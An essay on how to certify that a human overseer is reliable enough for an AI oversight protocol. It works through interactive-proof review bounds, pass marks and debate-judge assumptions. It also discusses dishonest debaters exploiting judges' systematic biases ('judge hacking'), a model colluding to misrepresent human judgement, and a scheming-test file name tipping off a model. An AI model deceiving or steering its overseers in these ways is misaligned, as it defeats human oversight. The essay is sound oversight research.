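# How to certify that a human overseer is competent enough for a given oversight protocol

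## What it means for an overseer to be competent for a protocol

In human oversight of an AI system, people watch what the system produces and step in when something is wrong. Examples include a radiologist correcting an AI-written scan report and a contractor picking the better of two chatbot answers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity meant to mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and judges its effectiveness by whether harms become rarer and less severe.

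Many safety arguments for AI systems ultimately rely on a human overseer, and they hold only if that person is good enough at the job. The existence of the job is no evidence of that. EDPS (2025), the European Union's data protection supervisor, warned that adding a human to a decision process does not inherently improve outcomes. Gan and Gan (2026) argue in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that the presence of reviewers in a process diagram does not show that they can still recognise the relevant errors.

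An oversight protocol is the fixed procedure that sets what the overseer sees, what help they get, what they decide and what follows from the decision.

- **Approving single outputs.** In an example from Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a language model draws up a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, draws one at random, and compares the entries with the original records. One mismatch sinks the schedule. Enough matches in a row, and the organiser accepts it.
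- **Judging a debate.** Two models argue for opposing answers, and a person who knows less than either of them names a winner. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) sets out the hope behind this: a good enough judge makes lying a losing strategy, even on questions the judge could not have answered alone.
- **Rating answers used in training.** A person marks answers as better or worse, and a developer trains a model on the marks. A single slip does little harm here. A slip that the rater makes every time becomes part of what the model learns, since a model trained this way may have no notion of truth apart from what people rate highly.

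### A relation between person, protocol and material

An overseer is competent for a protocol if they perform their role in it at least as reliably as the protocol's guarantee assumes, on its kind of material and under its working conditions. Nobody is competent to oversee in general, so an earlier finding about a person's competence no longer applies if the protocol or the material changes. Similarly, in test theory, validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a score, not to the test itself, as Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*.

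In a worked example from Zhang and colleagues, one person qualifies for one protocol and fails another. A model claims that a large table of numbers is the product of two other tables. The reviewer can either redo the whole multiplication or run five quick tests. Each test multiplies the tables by a random column of numbers and compares the results, and a wrong product passes at most half the time. Both methods use the same total effort and the same tools. The targets are to accept at most 5% of wrong products and to reject at most 10% of right ones.

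Redoing the multiplication is exact in principle, but the reviewer does it correctly with a probability of only about 0.938. The chance of accepting a wrong product can therefore be as high as 6.2%, so the reviewer fails. The quick tests demand so little of the reviewer's memory that running five in a row lowers that maximum to 3.3%, while the reviewer still accepts a right product at least 91.1% of the time, so the reviewer passes. Zhang and colleagues assumed how demanding each procedure is rather than measuring it, and halving the assumed load of the full multiplication would let the reviewer pass with it too. The example shows that the verdict on a person can depend on the protocol alone, but it doesn't establish that small checks suit people better.

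Competence also depends on the material under review. Peh and colleagues review research on performance assessment which found that success at one task only weakly predicts success at another, so reliably checking reports on database faults is little evidence that a reviewer can check reports on network faults. They also cite work in which people's ability with an AI assistant emerged as a distinct trait from their ability alone, so testing candidates without an assistant may not show how well they will perform with one.

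### What competence leaves out

Competence alone does not make a person an effective safeguard. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) name four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs causal power (such as a working stop button), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and what would avert it), self-control (which someone bored into inattention lacks) and fitting intentions. They deliberately leave competence off the list. In their account, it makes the other conditions easier to meet but is not itself a condition.

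Other writers divide the requirements for oversight differently. Gaube and colleagues list skill alongside authority, willingness and awareness of the situation. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that a person has real authority over an AI system only if they also have information, competence and time. The EU's AI Act, as Gan and Gan summarise it, requires competence, training and authority separately.

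The separation matters in practice. Suppose four reviewers let the same false report through. The first had no access to the logs, the second had six minutes for a job that takes forty, the third saw the flaw but had no power to stop the report, and the fourth earned a bonus for speed and did not look. More training would help none of them, and they would all have passed a competence test under comfortable conditions.

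A certification test still has to reproduce the time and information that the protocol gives the overseer. Zhang and colleagues model a reviewer's reliability as depending on the effort available for each check, how much the reviewer has to keep in mind, and the reviewer's expertise. Someone who passes with an hour per report might not pass with ten minutes. Motivation is harder to reproduce, because candidates who know they are being tested have an extra reason to try.

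Sterz and colleagues leave open how effective oversight must be in a given context. If a protocol states its error targets, they at least determine how competent the overseer must be, because the required reliability follows from them.

### A reviewer of technical reports

The rest of the discussion uses an invented example. A company uses an AI agent to investigate faults in its software. The agent writes technical reports, each ending in a conclusion such as "this change caused the slowdown", and a reviewer decides whether the company acts on that conclusion. In each check, the reviewer asks the agent for the evidence behind part of the report and follows a prescribed procedure to compare that evidence with the original records. The reviewer rejects the conclusion if any check fails and accepts it after four passed checks.

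A correctly executed check passes a false report with probability at most q = 0.20, whatever the agent writes and whatever happened in earlier checks. This false-pass bound depends on the design of the check, not on who carries it out. The company wants to accept a false report with probability at most δ = 1% and reject a true one with probability at most γ = 10%. Five percent of the agent's reports are false. For simplicity, we assume the agent always supplies adequate evidence when its report is true, so a correctly executed check never fails a true report.

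A bound of 0.20 is a strong assumption. If the conference schedule has 50 requirements and one of them fails, checking one requirement at random misses the conflict 98% of the time. To expose a false report at least four times in five, a check has to target the points on which the conclusion depends, and someone has to justify that design. The example assumes this has already been done.

If the reviewer carried out every check correctly, a false report would have a 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, chance of getting through four passes, which is well within the target. But people make mistakes, so we also need the execution reliability, c, which is a lower bound on the probability that this reviewer carries out a prescribed check correctly. The guarantee that Zhang and colleagues prove takes c as an input that each application must supply, and the purpose of certification is to establish it for a named person.

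### Two ways of being wrong

A reviewer can accept a bad report (false acceptance) or reject a good one (false rejection). The table gives the expected counts for 1,000 reports if the reviewer exactly meets both targets.

| Verdict | Report is true (950) | Report is false (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Correct acceptance: 855 | False acceptance: 0.5 |
| Reject | False rejection: 95 | Correct rejection, a "catch": 49.5 |

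Each rate is calculated within a column. The catch rate is the share of false reports that the reviewer rejects, here 99%, and it does not depend on the mix of true and false reports. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute because a reviewer who accepts everything is right 95% of the time in this company but catches no false reports. Looking only at the rejections makes the reviewer seem worse than they are, since about two in three rejections are mistakes even though the reviewer has met both targets.

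*EduPanel* (2026) studied an AI tool that assesses teaching videos. Human experts rated how far they agreed with the tool's outputs, some of which contained planted errors. Counting a rating of 2 or lower as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct outputs. In the invented company, that performance would just meet the target for false rejection but would let through 56% of false reports, when only 1% is permitted. The rates may differ for software faults, but these results suggest that experts can't be assumed to catch 99% of errors.

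A high catch rate alone is weak evidence of competence. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), whose overseers are language models rather than people, describes a 99% catch rate alongside the wrongful rejection of 58% of correct recommendations. An overseer could come close to that catch rate by being suspicious of everything. The study therefore also records whether an overseer who rejects a faulty output names the criterion that output violated.

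Both cases fit signal detection theory, the standard account of how people pick out a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to oversight. It treats a person's ability to tell good outputs from bad ones as separate from their readiness to call an output bad. If the *EduPanel* analysis had used a laxer cut-off, the same experts with the same ability would have caught more errors but also flagged more correct outputs.

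### Errors that repeat

Some of the reviewer's mistakes are random, such as occasionally misreading a timestamp. Others are systematic, meaning they recur on the same kind of case. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know that the first measurements after a restart are always slow will pass every report that relies on them. Repeating the review helps catch random errors. If two reviewers each miss 10% of false reports, independently and at random, both will miss a given false report 1% of the time. But a second reviewer doesn't help with cases that require knowledge both reviewers lack.

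A reviewer's average miss rate can conceal how often they miss the errors a particular agent makes. Ghanem shows that the share of flaws that escape both a builder and a checker depends on whether the two go wrong in the same places, so a checker's independence can only be judged relative to a given builder. In a hypothetical example, an agent writes two kinds of report equally often. It errs 1% of the time on the first kind, and the reviewer misses 5% of those errors. It errs 9% of the time on the second kind, and the reviewer misses 45% of those. A test with flaws spread evenly over both kinds would put the reviewer's miss rate at 25%. But nine tenths of the agent's own errors are of the second kind, so the reviewer misses 41% of the agent's errors overall.

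Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that training on human approval leaves an AI system's mistakes concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. The guarantee requires the reviewer to execute the check correctly with probability at least c for every answer the agent might give, not just on average. A reviewer who is right 98% of the time overall but always wrong about one kind of log cannot meet this requirement for any positive c if the agent can choose to rely on that kind of log.

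### When the examiner lacks the answers too

To measure any of these rates, an examiner must know which reports are false. But people most want oversight where the system knows more than the overseer, and there the examiner may know no more than the candidate. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes this problem for debate, where measuring whether the judge got the right answer requires an independent source of truth, but developers who had one would train on it directly.

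A panel of experts cannot always establish whether an overseer's judgements are correct. Bowkis and colleagues describe tasks that lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about the safety of a future model. Human approval of an answer to such a task does not indicate that the answer is correct. They note that 19th-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light. A panel of those physicists would presumably have marked down a candidate for doubting it.

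The remaining option is to test people where the examiner knows the answers, either in a field with settled facts that the candidate lacks or on material where the examiner has planted flaws. Both methods require inferring from the tested cases how the candidate would perform on untested ones. Knowledge often fails to carry over from one field to another. The ability to weigh an argument might carry over better, but *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* treats that as an open empirical question. Planted flaws are limited to those a person thought of. Bowkis and colleagues describe one that a person probably wouldn't think of: an agent builds a test of whether a model is secretly scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which tips off the model under test. The range of cases a certificate can cover depends mostly on how well someone can defend the inference from tested to untested cases.

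### The order of the work

To certify a reviewer of technical reports, the company first uses the false-pass bound, the four checks and the two targets to calculate the lowest acceptable execution reliability. Without that figure, it couldn't tell whether a test score was high enough. It then screens candidates by checking their credentials and giving them a short entry test, because these steps cost far less than a full examination. The remaining candidates take a test on reports whose truth the examiner knows, with the time limits and tools of the real job. Anyone whose result meets the requirement, after an allowance for luck in a test of limited length, receives a dated certificate stating that they met this standard on this test, for this protocol and this kind of report. The company has to keep monitoring after certification, since the reviewer, the agent and the reports can all change.

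## Working out how reliable the overseer must be

A protocol's guarantee is that few bad outputs get through and few good ones get rejected. To set a pass mark for the overseer, we need to know how their mistakes affect each part of that guarantee. Zhang and colleagues work this out for a protocol in which a person questions a language model about one fixed claim and checks the answers.

The protocol borrows from interactive proofs in theoretical computer science, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. The verifier asks partly random questions, which a prover defending a false claim will probably fail. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) defines the two error rates by which researchers judge such a procedure. The soundness error is the chance of accepting a false claim, even from a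 prover that chooses its strategy to deceive. The completeness error is the chance of rejecting an honest proof of a true claim. In oversight, these are the rates of false acceptance and false rejection.

In the classical theory, the verifier is an algorithm that carries out every check correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as an Interactive Zero-knowledge Proof Protocol* (Zhang and Sedoc, 2025) gave that role to an idealised person. The 2026 protocol allows for human mistakes by taking the person's execution reliability, c, as an input, so we can also calculate the c that a given guarantee requires.

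### How the review runs

In the invented company, the agent is the prover, the reviewer is the verifier, and the claim is the conclusion of a technical report. Under the protocol, a review goes like this:

1. The agent submits its conclusion with a supporting argument. The conclusion and the records it refers to then stay fixed. If the agent changes its conclusion, a new review begins.
2. The reviewer chooses a question, and the agent replies with evidence.
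3. The reviewer carries out a prescribed check on that evidence. One failed check ends the review with a rejection.
4. Each passed check raises an evidence value. The reviewer accepts once this value reaches a threshold fixed in advance, and otherwise asks another question.
5. A reviewer who uses up the round budget, T, before reaching the threshold rejects the report. The budget reflects limited attention.

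A question counts as an evidence check only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it, no matter how the agent replies. Asking the agent to explain a graph may help the reviewer decide where to look next, but it provides no evidence and still uses up a round. Running out of rounds leads to rejection, so a rejected report isn't necessarily false.

### From one check to four

Suppose the report is false. A check will expose it if the reviewer carries out the check correctly, which has probability at least c, and the correctly executed check then fails, which has probability at least 1 − q. So the check fails with probability at least c(1 − q), and the false report passes with probability at most

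1 − c(1 − q).

This is the implemented false-pass bound, which applies to the check as a fallible person actually performs it. With q = 0.20 and c = 0.98, it is 0.216, the sum of two ways a false report can get past the check. The reviewer can do everything right and the check can still miss the flaw (0.98 × 0.20 = 0.196), or the reviewer can slip (0.02).

The formula assumes that the report passes whenever the reviewer slips. This is pessimistic, because some slips would accidentally cause a false report to fail, but it is exact for a reviewer whose slips always favour the report.

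A false report has to pass all n checks, so the bounds multiply:

probability of accepting a false report ≤ [1 − c(1 − q)]ⁿ.

A true report can fail for two reasons. The agent may give inadequate evidence, such as a citation to the wrong log, or the reviewer may botch the check. Write a for a lower bound on the probability that an honest agent's reply is adequate, meaning truthful, checkable and sufficient to pass a correctly executed check. Then

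probability of accepting a true report ≥ (a × c)ⁿ.

This time the formula counts every slip as a failure. Both formulas therefore assume that the reviewer's mistakes do the most harm they can.

Both formulas require each bound to hold in every round, whatever happened in earlier ones, but the rounds don't have to be independent. If a reviewer is 98% reliable on the first check but skims the fourth because the first three passed, we can't set c to 0.98. If we know how c falls over the review, we can multiply the values for each round.

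### The two theorems

The evidence value starts at 1, and each passed check divides it by the implemented false-pass bound. The acceptance threshold is 1/δ, which is 100 for the company's 1% target. At c = 0.98, each pass multiplies the value by about 4.63. Three passes bring it to 99.2, just short of the threshold, so a reviewer with this reliability needs a fourth, which brings it to 459. The odds that the report is true also depend on how many of the agent's reports are false, so the evidence value doesn't measure those odds.

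By the soundness theorem, if a claim is false and c and q are valid bounds, the probability that the evidence value ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. This holds for every agent strategy, including those that adapt to the reviewer's earlier questions.

The proof treats the evidence value like a gambler's stake. In each round, a false claim either passes, which multiplies the stake, or fails, which wipes it out. The multiplier is just small enough that the stake cannot grow on average. A gambler who starts with £1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching £100, however long they play.

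The completeness theorem covers true claims from an honest agent. If K error-free rounds are enough to reach the threshold and K fits within the round budget, the probability of acceptance is at least the product of a × c over those K rounds. The proof considers one way to reach acceptance, in which the agent replies adequately and the reviewer checks correctly in every round. Every check then passes, so the claim reaches the threshold. If all earlier rounds were error-free, the next one is too with probability at least a × c, and multiplying these probabilities gives the bound.

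Zhang and colleagues call a review (δ, γ)-certified if its bounds prove that a false claim gets through no more often than δ and that an honest agent's true claim fails no more often than γ. The term describes a review procedure together with its bounds, whereas a certificate in the company's sense belongs to a named person. A review that isn't certified may still meet these targets in practice.

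### The pass mark

The company requires four passed checks, with q = 0.20, δ = 1%, γ = 10% and, for simplicity, a = 1. For false acceptance, we need

(1 − 0.8c)⁴ ≤ 0.01, so 1 − 0.8c ≤ 0.316, so c ≥ 0.855.

For false rejection, we need

c⁴ ≥ 0.90, so c ≥ 0.974.

One reviewer has to meet both targets, so the pass mark is 0.974, which allows about one slip in 38 checks.

The false rejection target requires a more reliable reviewer than the false acceptance target does, even though it is ten times looser. A single slip may be enough to reject a true report, while a false report has to get past four checks, each of which would usually expose it. A reviewer with c = 0.90 would accept at most 0.6% of false reports, comfortably within the target, but might reject as many as 34% of true ones. If the company could reinvestigate that many sound conclusions, it could loosen γ and hire the reviewer. It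 shouldn't do the same for a reviewer below 0.855, because the false acceptance rate could then exceed its target.

HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator for sites with major accident hazards, assumes that an operator in a well-designed system typically fails to take the correct action one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and with continued monitoring, that falls to one in a hundred at best. If those figures carried over to reviewing reports, a typical reviewer would meet the 0.855 mark but not the 0.974 one, and one working under the best conditions would meet both. The figures describe people running industrial plants, so they can't replace a measurement of the company's reviewer, but they suggest that the company shouldn't expect 0.974 from an ordinary reviewer under ordinary conditions.

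The agent's reliability also affects the pass mark. If the agent gives adequate evidence only 99% of the time, the reviewer needs a c of 0.984 to compensate. If it does so less than 97.4% of the time, even a perfect reviewer can't guarantee the false-rejection target, and the company has to improve the agent or change the protocol.

### What a wrong figure costs

Suppose the company believes that c is 0.98 when it is really 0.70. It would think that a false report has at most a 0.2% chance of acceptance. The correct bound is 3.7%, about 17 times higher and well above the 1% target. The lower c roughly doubles the chance that a false report passes one check, from 0.216 to 0.44, and that difference compounds over four checks.

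The company might not notice if the reviewer errs only by accepting evidence they should have rejected. Such a reviewer never rejects a true report, so their record looks better than that of a careful colleague who occasionally does.

Overestimating how often reviewers succeed can also lead a developer to send them too few cases. *READY or Not* (2026) presents a method for deciding which of an AI agent's cases can go ahead and which need human review. The method uses a declared assumption about the success rate of that review. The study repeated the procedure with assumed rates from 80% to 100%, leaving the evidence about the agent unchanged. Higher assumed rates allowed a lower threshold, which meant accepting more of the agent's work. The accepted work was less reliable as a result, and it could fail a test on held-out cases that a more cautious policy had passed.

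### Why more checks don't always help

Each additional check gives both false and true reports another chance to fail. The table shows the value of c that the company's reviewer would need for different numbers of checks, with everything else unchanged.

| Checks | c needed to limit false acceptance | c needed to limit false rejection | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Not achievable | 0.949 | None |
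| 3 | 0.981 | 0.965 | 0.981 |
| 4 | 0.855 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| 5 | 0.752 | 0.979 | 0.979 |
| 6 | 0.670 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| 10 | 0.461 | 0.990 | 0.990 |

Two checks aren't enough even for a perfect reviewer, since a false report would pass both up to 4% of the time. Four checks give the lowest pass mark. A company that uses more than four to be careful needs a better reviewer.

For a given reviewer, Zhang and colleagues call the lengths that meet both targets the effective region. With c = 0.98 throughout, the company's region contains only lengths of four and five checks. With c = 0.70, it is empty. Six checks would bring false acceptance under 1%, but the guaranteed acceptance rate for true reports would fall to 12%.

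This trade-off is less severe for software. The automated verifiers in one group of tasks in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* have soundness errors below one in eight million. A reviewer with c = 0.98 could match that with 11 of the company's checks, but might reject a fifth of true reports.

### Effort, load and expertise

So far c has been a fixed number, but it depends on working conditions. Zhang and colleagues offer an illustrative model:

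c = f(effort, expertise) × exp(−load ÷ r(expertise)).

The first factor, f, rises with the effort spent on a check and with the reviewer's expertise and tools. The second shrinks as the reviewer has to read and keep more in mind, but more slowly for experts, because r grows with expertise.

Long reviews have a second drawback in the model. If the reviewer has a fixed amount of effort, each additional check leaves less for the others, so c falls as n rises. One calculation uses looser targets of 10% for false acceptance and 20% for false rejection. With 20 units of effort, the reviewer can meet these targets using two to four checks. With 180 units, the maximum rises to ten checks, but the minimum is still two.

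The nuclear industry has used a comparable approach for decades. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traces the history of a method that starts from a standard error rate, 1% for tasks involving diagnosis, and multiplies it to reflect conditions such as time pressure, training and the quality of written procedures. In the 1995 version, poor procedures multiplied the error rate by five, and missing procedures by ten. A reviewer who starts at 1% would fall below the company's pass mark with any multiplier above 2.6, so on these figures poor procedures alone would disqualify an otherwise good reviewer.

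Boring and Blackman warn that the factors may not multiply or act separately. They also report that some values came from expert judgement where data were lacking. Zhang and colleagues had even less evidence for their numbers, which they chose for illustration. Models like these can help an examiner decide which conditions a test must reproduce, but they can't supply the value of c needed for a guarantee.

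### When small checks beat one large one

The same model explains why, in the earlier matrix multiplication example, the reviewer qualified with five quick tests but not by redoing the whole calculation. Redoing it is an exact check (q = 0), so a wrong product can get through only if the reviewer slips. But no later check catches those slips, and at the assumed load of 0.20, c is 0.938, which is too low to meet the 5% target.

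Each quick test is much weaker, with q = 0.5. But its assumed load is at most 0.014, so c stays above 0.99, and repeating the test lowers the false-acceptance bound. Four tests bring the bound down to 6.5%, and a fifth brings it within the target. A sixth would push the guaranteed acceptance of right products below the required 90%, so exactly five tests are needed.

Each small check has to be more reliable than the large check it replaces. Each quick test needs a c of about 0.989, whereas redoing the multiplication needs only 0.95. The reduction in load has to make up for both this stricter requirement and the smaller effort spent on each check. In this example, splitting the effort does not reduce reliability, because the model's effort term already reaches its ceiling at the 24 units each quick test receives. With a higher ceiling, the full multiplication would benefit from its 120 units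 and the comparison would be closer. Greater expertise can also remove the advantage of small checks, since an expert copes better with the large check.

Small checks also need a good chance of exposing an error. A quick matrix test mixes columns at random, so a single wrong entry has at least an even chance of showing up. Checking one randomly chosen requirement of a conference schedule tests only that requirement. For a schedule with 100 requirements, a 5% target for false acceptance and a reviewer with c = 0.90, Zhang and colleagues calculate that the schedule would have to pass 332 checks to be accepted. Checking every requirement once would be far less work, but that is a different protocol and would need its own error analysis.

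Evidence from human judges gives little reason to assume that splitting a review into steps makes it reliable. The research organisation Ought (2020) had judges assess single steps of an argument about a text, while experts who had read the whole text supplied the correct answers. A claim counted as true only if the judges found every step likely to be valid, much as a report in the company's protocol fails if it fails one check. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of the work, the judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

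### What the calculation takes as given

The pass mark is only as reliable as the values of c, q and a used to calculate it. The theorems show how to combine these values but not how to obtain them.

Since c has to hold for every reply at every point in a review, it has to cover errors that are hard to see and accurate replies that are hard to check, such as 4,000 lines of genuine log when 20 would be enough. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 55% of planted errors that were off by four points on the rating scale but only 29% of those that were off by two. If an agent made only two-point errors, the overall catch rate of 44% would greatly overstate the overseer's reliability.

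The way an agent presents its answer can also change how people judge it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates AI answers to difficult exam problems. Half the answers were wrong. Participants who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the right ones and, on the study's accuracy figures, about 53% of the wrong ones. When an explanation argued for the answer, those shares rose to 75% and 58%. When the explanation argued both for and against, they were 68% and 47%. Each group had only 25 people, and participants had no prescribed check to follow, so none of these figures is an estimate of c. The results are still a reason to test reviewers on persuasive replies as well as plain ones.

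The false-pass bound, q, has to come from the structure of the task. For the matrix test it comes from arithmetic, and for the schedule it comes from random selection from a complete list. The company's 0.20 would need a comparable argument. A reviewer who departs from the designed check also weakens the bound. Suppose they use it only half the time, chosen at random, and follow hunches otherwise. The hunches may well be good, but without a bound of their own they must be assumed to pass every false report, so q rises from 0.20 to 0.60. A false report could then pass four checks 13% of the time even with a perfect reviewer. The company can still let reviewers follow hunches in addition to the four designed checks.

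The guarantee also covers only one review of one fixed claim. If the agent can reword a rejected report and resubmit it, each attempt is another chance for a false report to be accepted. At c = 0.98, five attempts are enough to raise the total false-acceptance bound above 1%, so the company would have to limit resubmissions or demand more of each later review.

Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with a language model as the reviewer, but its verdicts did not follow prescribed checks or an evidence threshold. Most of the results come from *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), which states that the formal guarantees do not carry over to such a set-up. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of true answers and 15% of false ones without any revision. On a harder set of expert questions, it accepted 25% of the true answers and 32% of the false ones.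 Sedoc and colleagues attribute the failure on the harder set to the verifier lacking the knowledge to challenge what it reads. Something similar could happen to a person, but the simulations involve no human attention or fatigue and can't provide a value of c for anyone.

No one has yet tested whether people can carry out such checks reliably enough. Zhang and colleagues propose giving people the same claims, tools and total time under three conditions: one large check, small checks on evidence already laid out, and small checks on evidence the person has to request. Experimenters would record each check as well as the final verdict, so they could tell whether a person who reached a wrong verdict lacked the evidence or misread it.

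## What debate protocols assume about their human judges

The guarantee for the four-check review includes a number, c, for the reviewer's mistakes, which lets the company calculate a pass mark. Most of the theory of debate has no such number, so before anyone can certify a debate judge, we have to find where each result relies on the judge and what it assumes about them.

During training, the developer rewards whichever of the two debating models the judge names as the winner. The original question is usually too big for the judge, so the models narrow it down. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes a large change to a program while a second model looks for flaws. The second model claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, the second disputes a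 single step, and they end up disagreeing about which version of a library the program uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the program, but the verdict on the whole change now depends on the answer.

### The human as an oracle

Theorists represent the judge as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer in one step. They also imagine a procedure, M, that would settle the question under debate by consulting the oracle a great many times. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of M that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge consider every branch. M is far too long to run in practice, but debate should reach the same answer while a judge looks at only one branch.

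The theorems are about the shortcut, and the claim that M itself gives good answers is a separate assumption. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, writes this assumption as "M(H) is safe", where H stands for the human answers. It requires M to handle two kinds of human error. If people answer erratically, M has to query them often enough to correct for the noise. If people are systematically wrong about some questions, M has to reach its conclusion through other questions. Irving considers this a demanding requirement.

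One way to avoid the problem is to let human judgement define what counts as correct, so that the judge can't make a mistake. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) does this, with the drafting of a legal contract as its motivating case. The definition is reasonable for a contract, whose meaning depends partly on how people read it. It doesn't suit the invented company, because whether a software change caused the slowdown doesn't depend on what the reviewer thinks. Zhang and colleagues point to this definition as the difference between debate theory and their own protocol, which allows for human mistakes.

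In the 2023 protocol, people answer questions only during training. After deployment, the models still debate, but no human takes part, and the user trusts the first model's answer unless the second objects. A certificate for this protocol would cover the people whose judgements trained the models, and their mistakes could still affect the models' answers after training ends.

### How much depends on one judgement

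*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little of a debate the judge has to read. One debater writes out every step of a computation, and the other either accepts it or points to a faulty step. The judge reads which step is in dispute and checks its result against its two inputs. For a computation of s steps, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps.

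The proof assumes a judge who never makes mistakes. If the judge gets the disputed step wrong 5% of the time, the verdict is wrong 5% of the time, because no later step can correct the error. In the company's protocol, by contrast, a false report has to get past four checks.

One variant of the 2023 protocol handles an oracle whose answers vary at random by having the verifier ask it the disputed question many times and average the replies. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives constants for this variant that imply about 20 million replies to a single question, even in the least demanding case. Those constants serve the proof, and nobody would use them to run a debate. Averaging also can't remove an error that most people share, however many replies the verifier collects.

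### Why training removes some errors and reinforces others

If a judge picks the wrong winner in 10% of debates, at random, an honest debater wins 90% of the time and a dishonest one 10%. Training therefore still favours honesty, but with a weaker signal. In general, a random error rate of e gives honesty a win-rate advantage of 1 − 2e, which is positive for any e below one half.

Now take a judge who is wrong in only 2% of debates, but is always wrong when a debate depends on measurements made just after a restart. This judge is more accurate overall, but the dishonest side wins every restart debate, and more training reinforces dishonesty in those debates. Training also rewards a debater for steering other arguments towards restarts, so the error rate won't stay at 2%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), an experiment with human and AI judges,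 calls this exploitation of a judge's biases "judge hacking". Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, also warn that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in oversight, and Bowkis and colleagues expect the same pressure to act on automated research.

Many human errors are hard to place in either group. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on Irving's post, notes that tired, rushed or stressed people make more mistakes, and that manipulation produces mistakes in a particular direction. If a debater can tire the judge with a long argument, even errors from fatigue, which look random, depend on something the debater controls, and training can exploit them.

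Random errors also average out only over many judgements. Someone who rates thousands of training debates can be competent enough with a random error rate that would disqualify the company's reviewer, because each of the reviewer's mistakes may let through a false report or block a true one.

### The human-input part of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that is trained by debate and then does research inside an AI company. They limit it to a low-stakes setting, where serious harm would require many bad actions. One branch of the argument concerns the quality of the human input.

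Debate protocols assume that random errors will average out over training, so a case for using one must show that systematic error stays within a bound. Because a model that imitates human judges decides the debates, this requires limits on both how far human judgements depart from reality and how far the model departs from human judgements. If people are systematically wrong on up to 3% of questions and the model differs from them on up to 2%, the training signal could be wrong on up to 5%. The model might even misrepresent human judgement deliberately, perhaps in collusion with the agent, and certifying the human judges would not prevent this.

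As evidence for the human bound, Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates. In a field such as mathematics, examiners can compare the judges' verdicts with known answers. Elsewhere, they can at least see whether the verdicts look reasonable and whether the judges fall for known biases. The sketch lists three doubts about this evidence:

- Nobody knows what level of systematic error is low enough. The safety case has no formula like the one behind the company's pass mark.
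- Results from checkable fields may not carry over to others. A judge who reliably spots a false step in a proof may still accept a plausible but wrong account of why an experiment failed.
- Judges may have biases that nobody has discovered, and nobody designs a test for a bias they don't know about.

The last doubt looks the hardest to remove. Theory could supply the missing formula, and experiments could show how far results carry over, but a judge who passes a test for every known bias may still have unknown ones. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be among the most challenging parts of the case. They are tentatively optimistic that better tools, judge selection and protocols would help. One idea is to let debaters block the kinds of claim that people tend to get wrong.

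### Tolerating errors in unknown places

Irving proposes replacing the assumption "M(H) is safe" with a weaker one, that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions and nobody knows which ones. In his protocol, Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob may choose up to a fraction ε of all questions and, whenever the debate consults a human on one of them, replace the answer with any he likes. If Alice still wins, her argument doesn't depend on any set of answers that small, so it holds wherever the human errors are. This works for debaters with unlimited computing power, but Irving is unsure how much of it works for realistic ones.

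The assumption is also incomplete until someone specifies which questions ε refers to. Suppose one in a thousand of engineers' usual questions concerns measurements after a restart, and the reviewer gets all of these wrong and everything else right. The reviewer's error rate is 0.1%, but it rises to 50% if trained debaters steer half their debates to those questions. Irving distinguishes the natural distribution of questions, which people ordinarily meet, from the induced distribution, which trained debaters produce. An examiner can always sample the induced distribution by running the debaters and recording the questions that reach the judge. But further training may change those questions, and then the old test no longer covers the ones the judge gets.

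Wei Dai, another commenter, objects that the questions relevant to any one claim may be a tiny fraction of all questions, so Bob could overrule every answer that matters and Alice could hardly ever win. Irving's reply doesn't address this. Dai also asks how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers. Irving first suggests comparing ordinary judgements with those of larger, more expert teams that have more time, in cases where such teams are more accurate. He also suggests raising ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lowering it a little. This second method would set the tolerance near the highest level that still allows useful work, which provides no evidence about the judges.

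### What the newer protocols need from a judge

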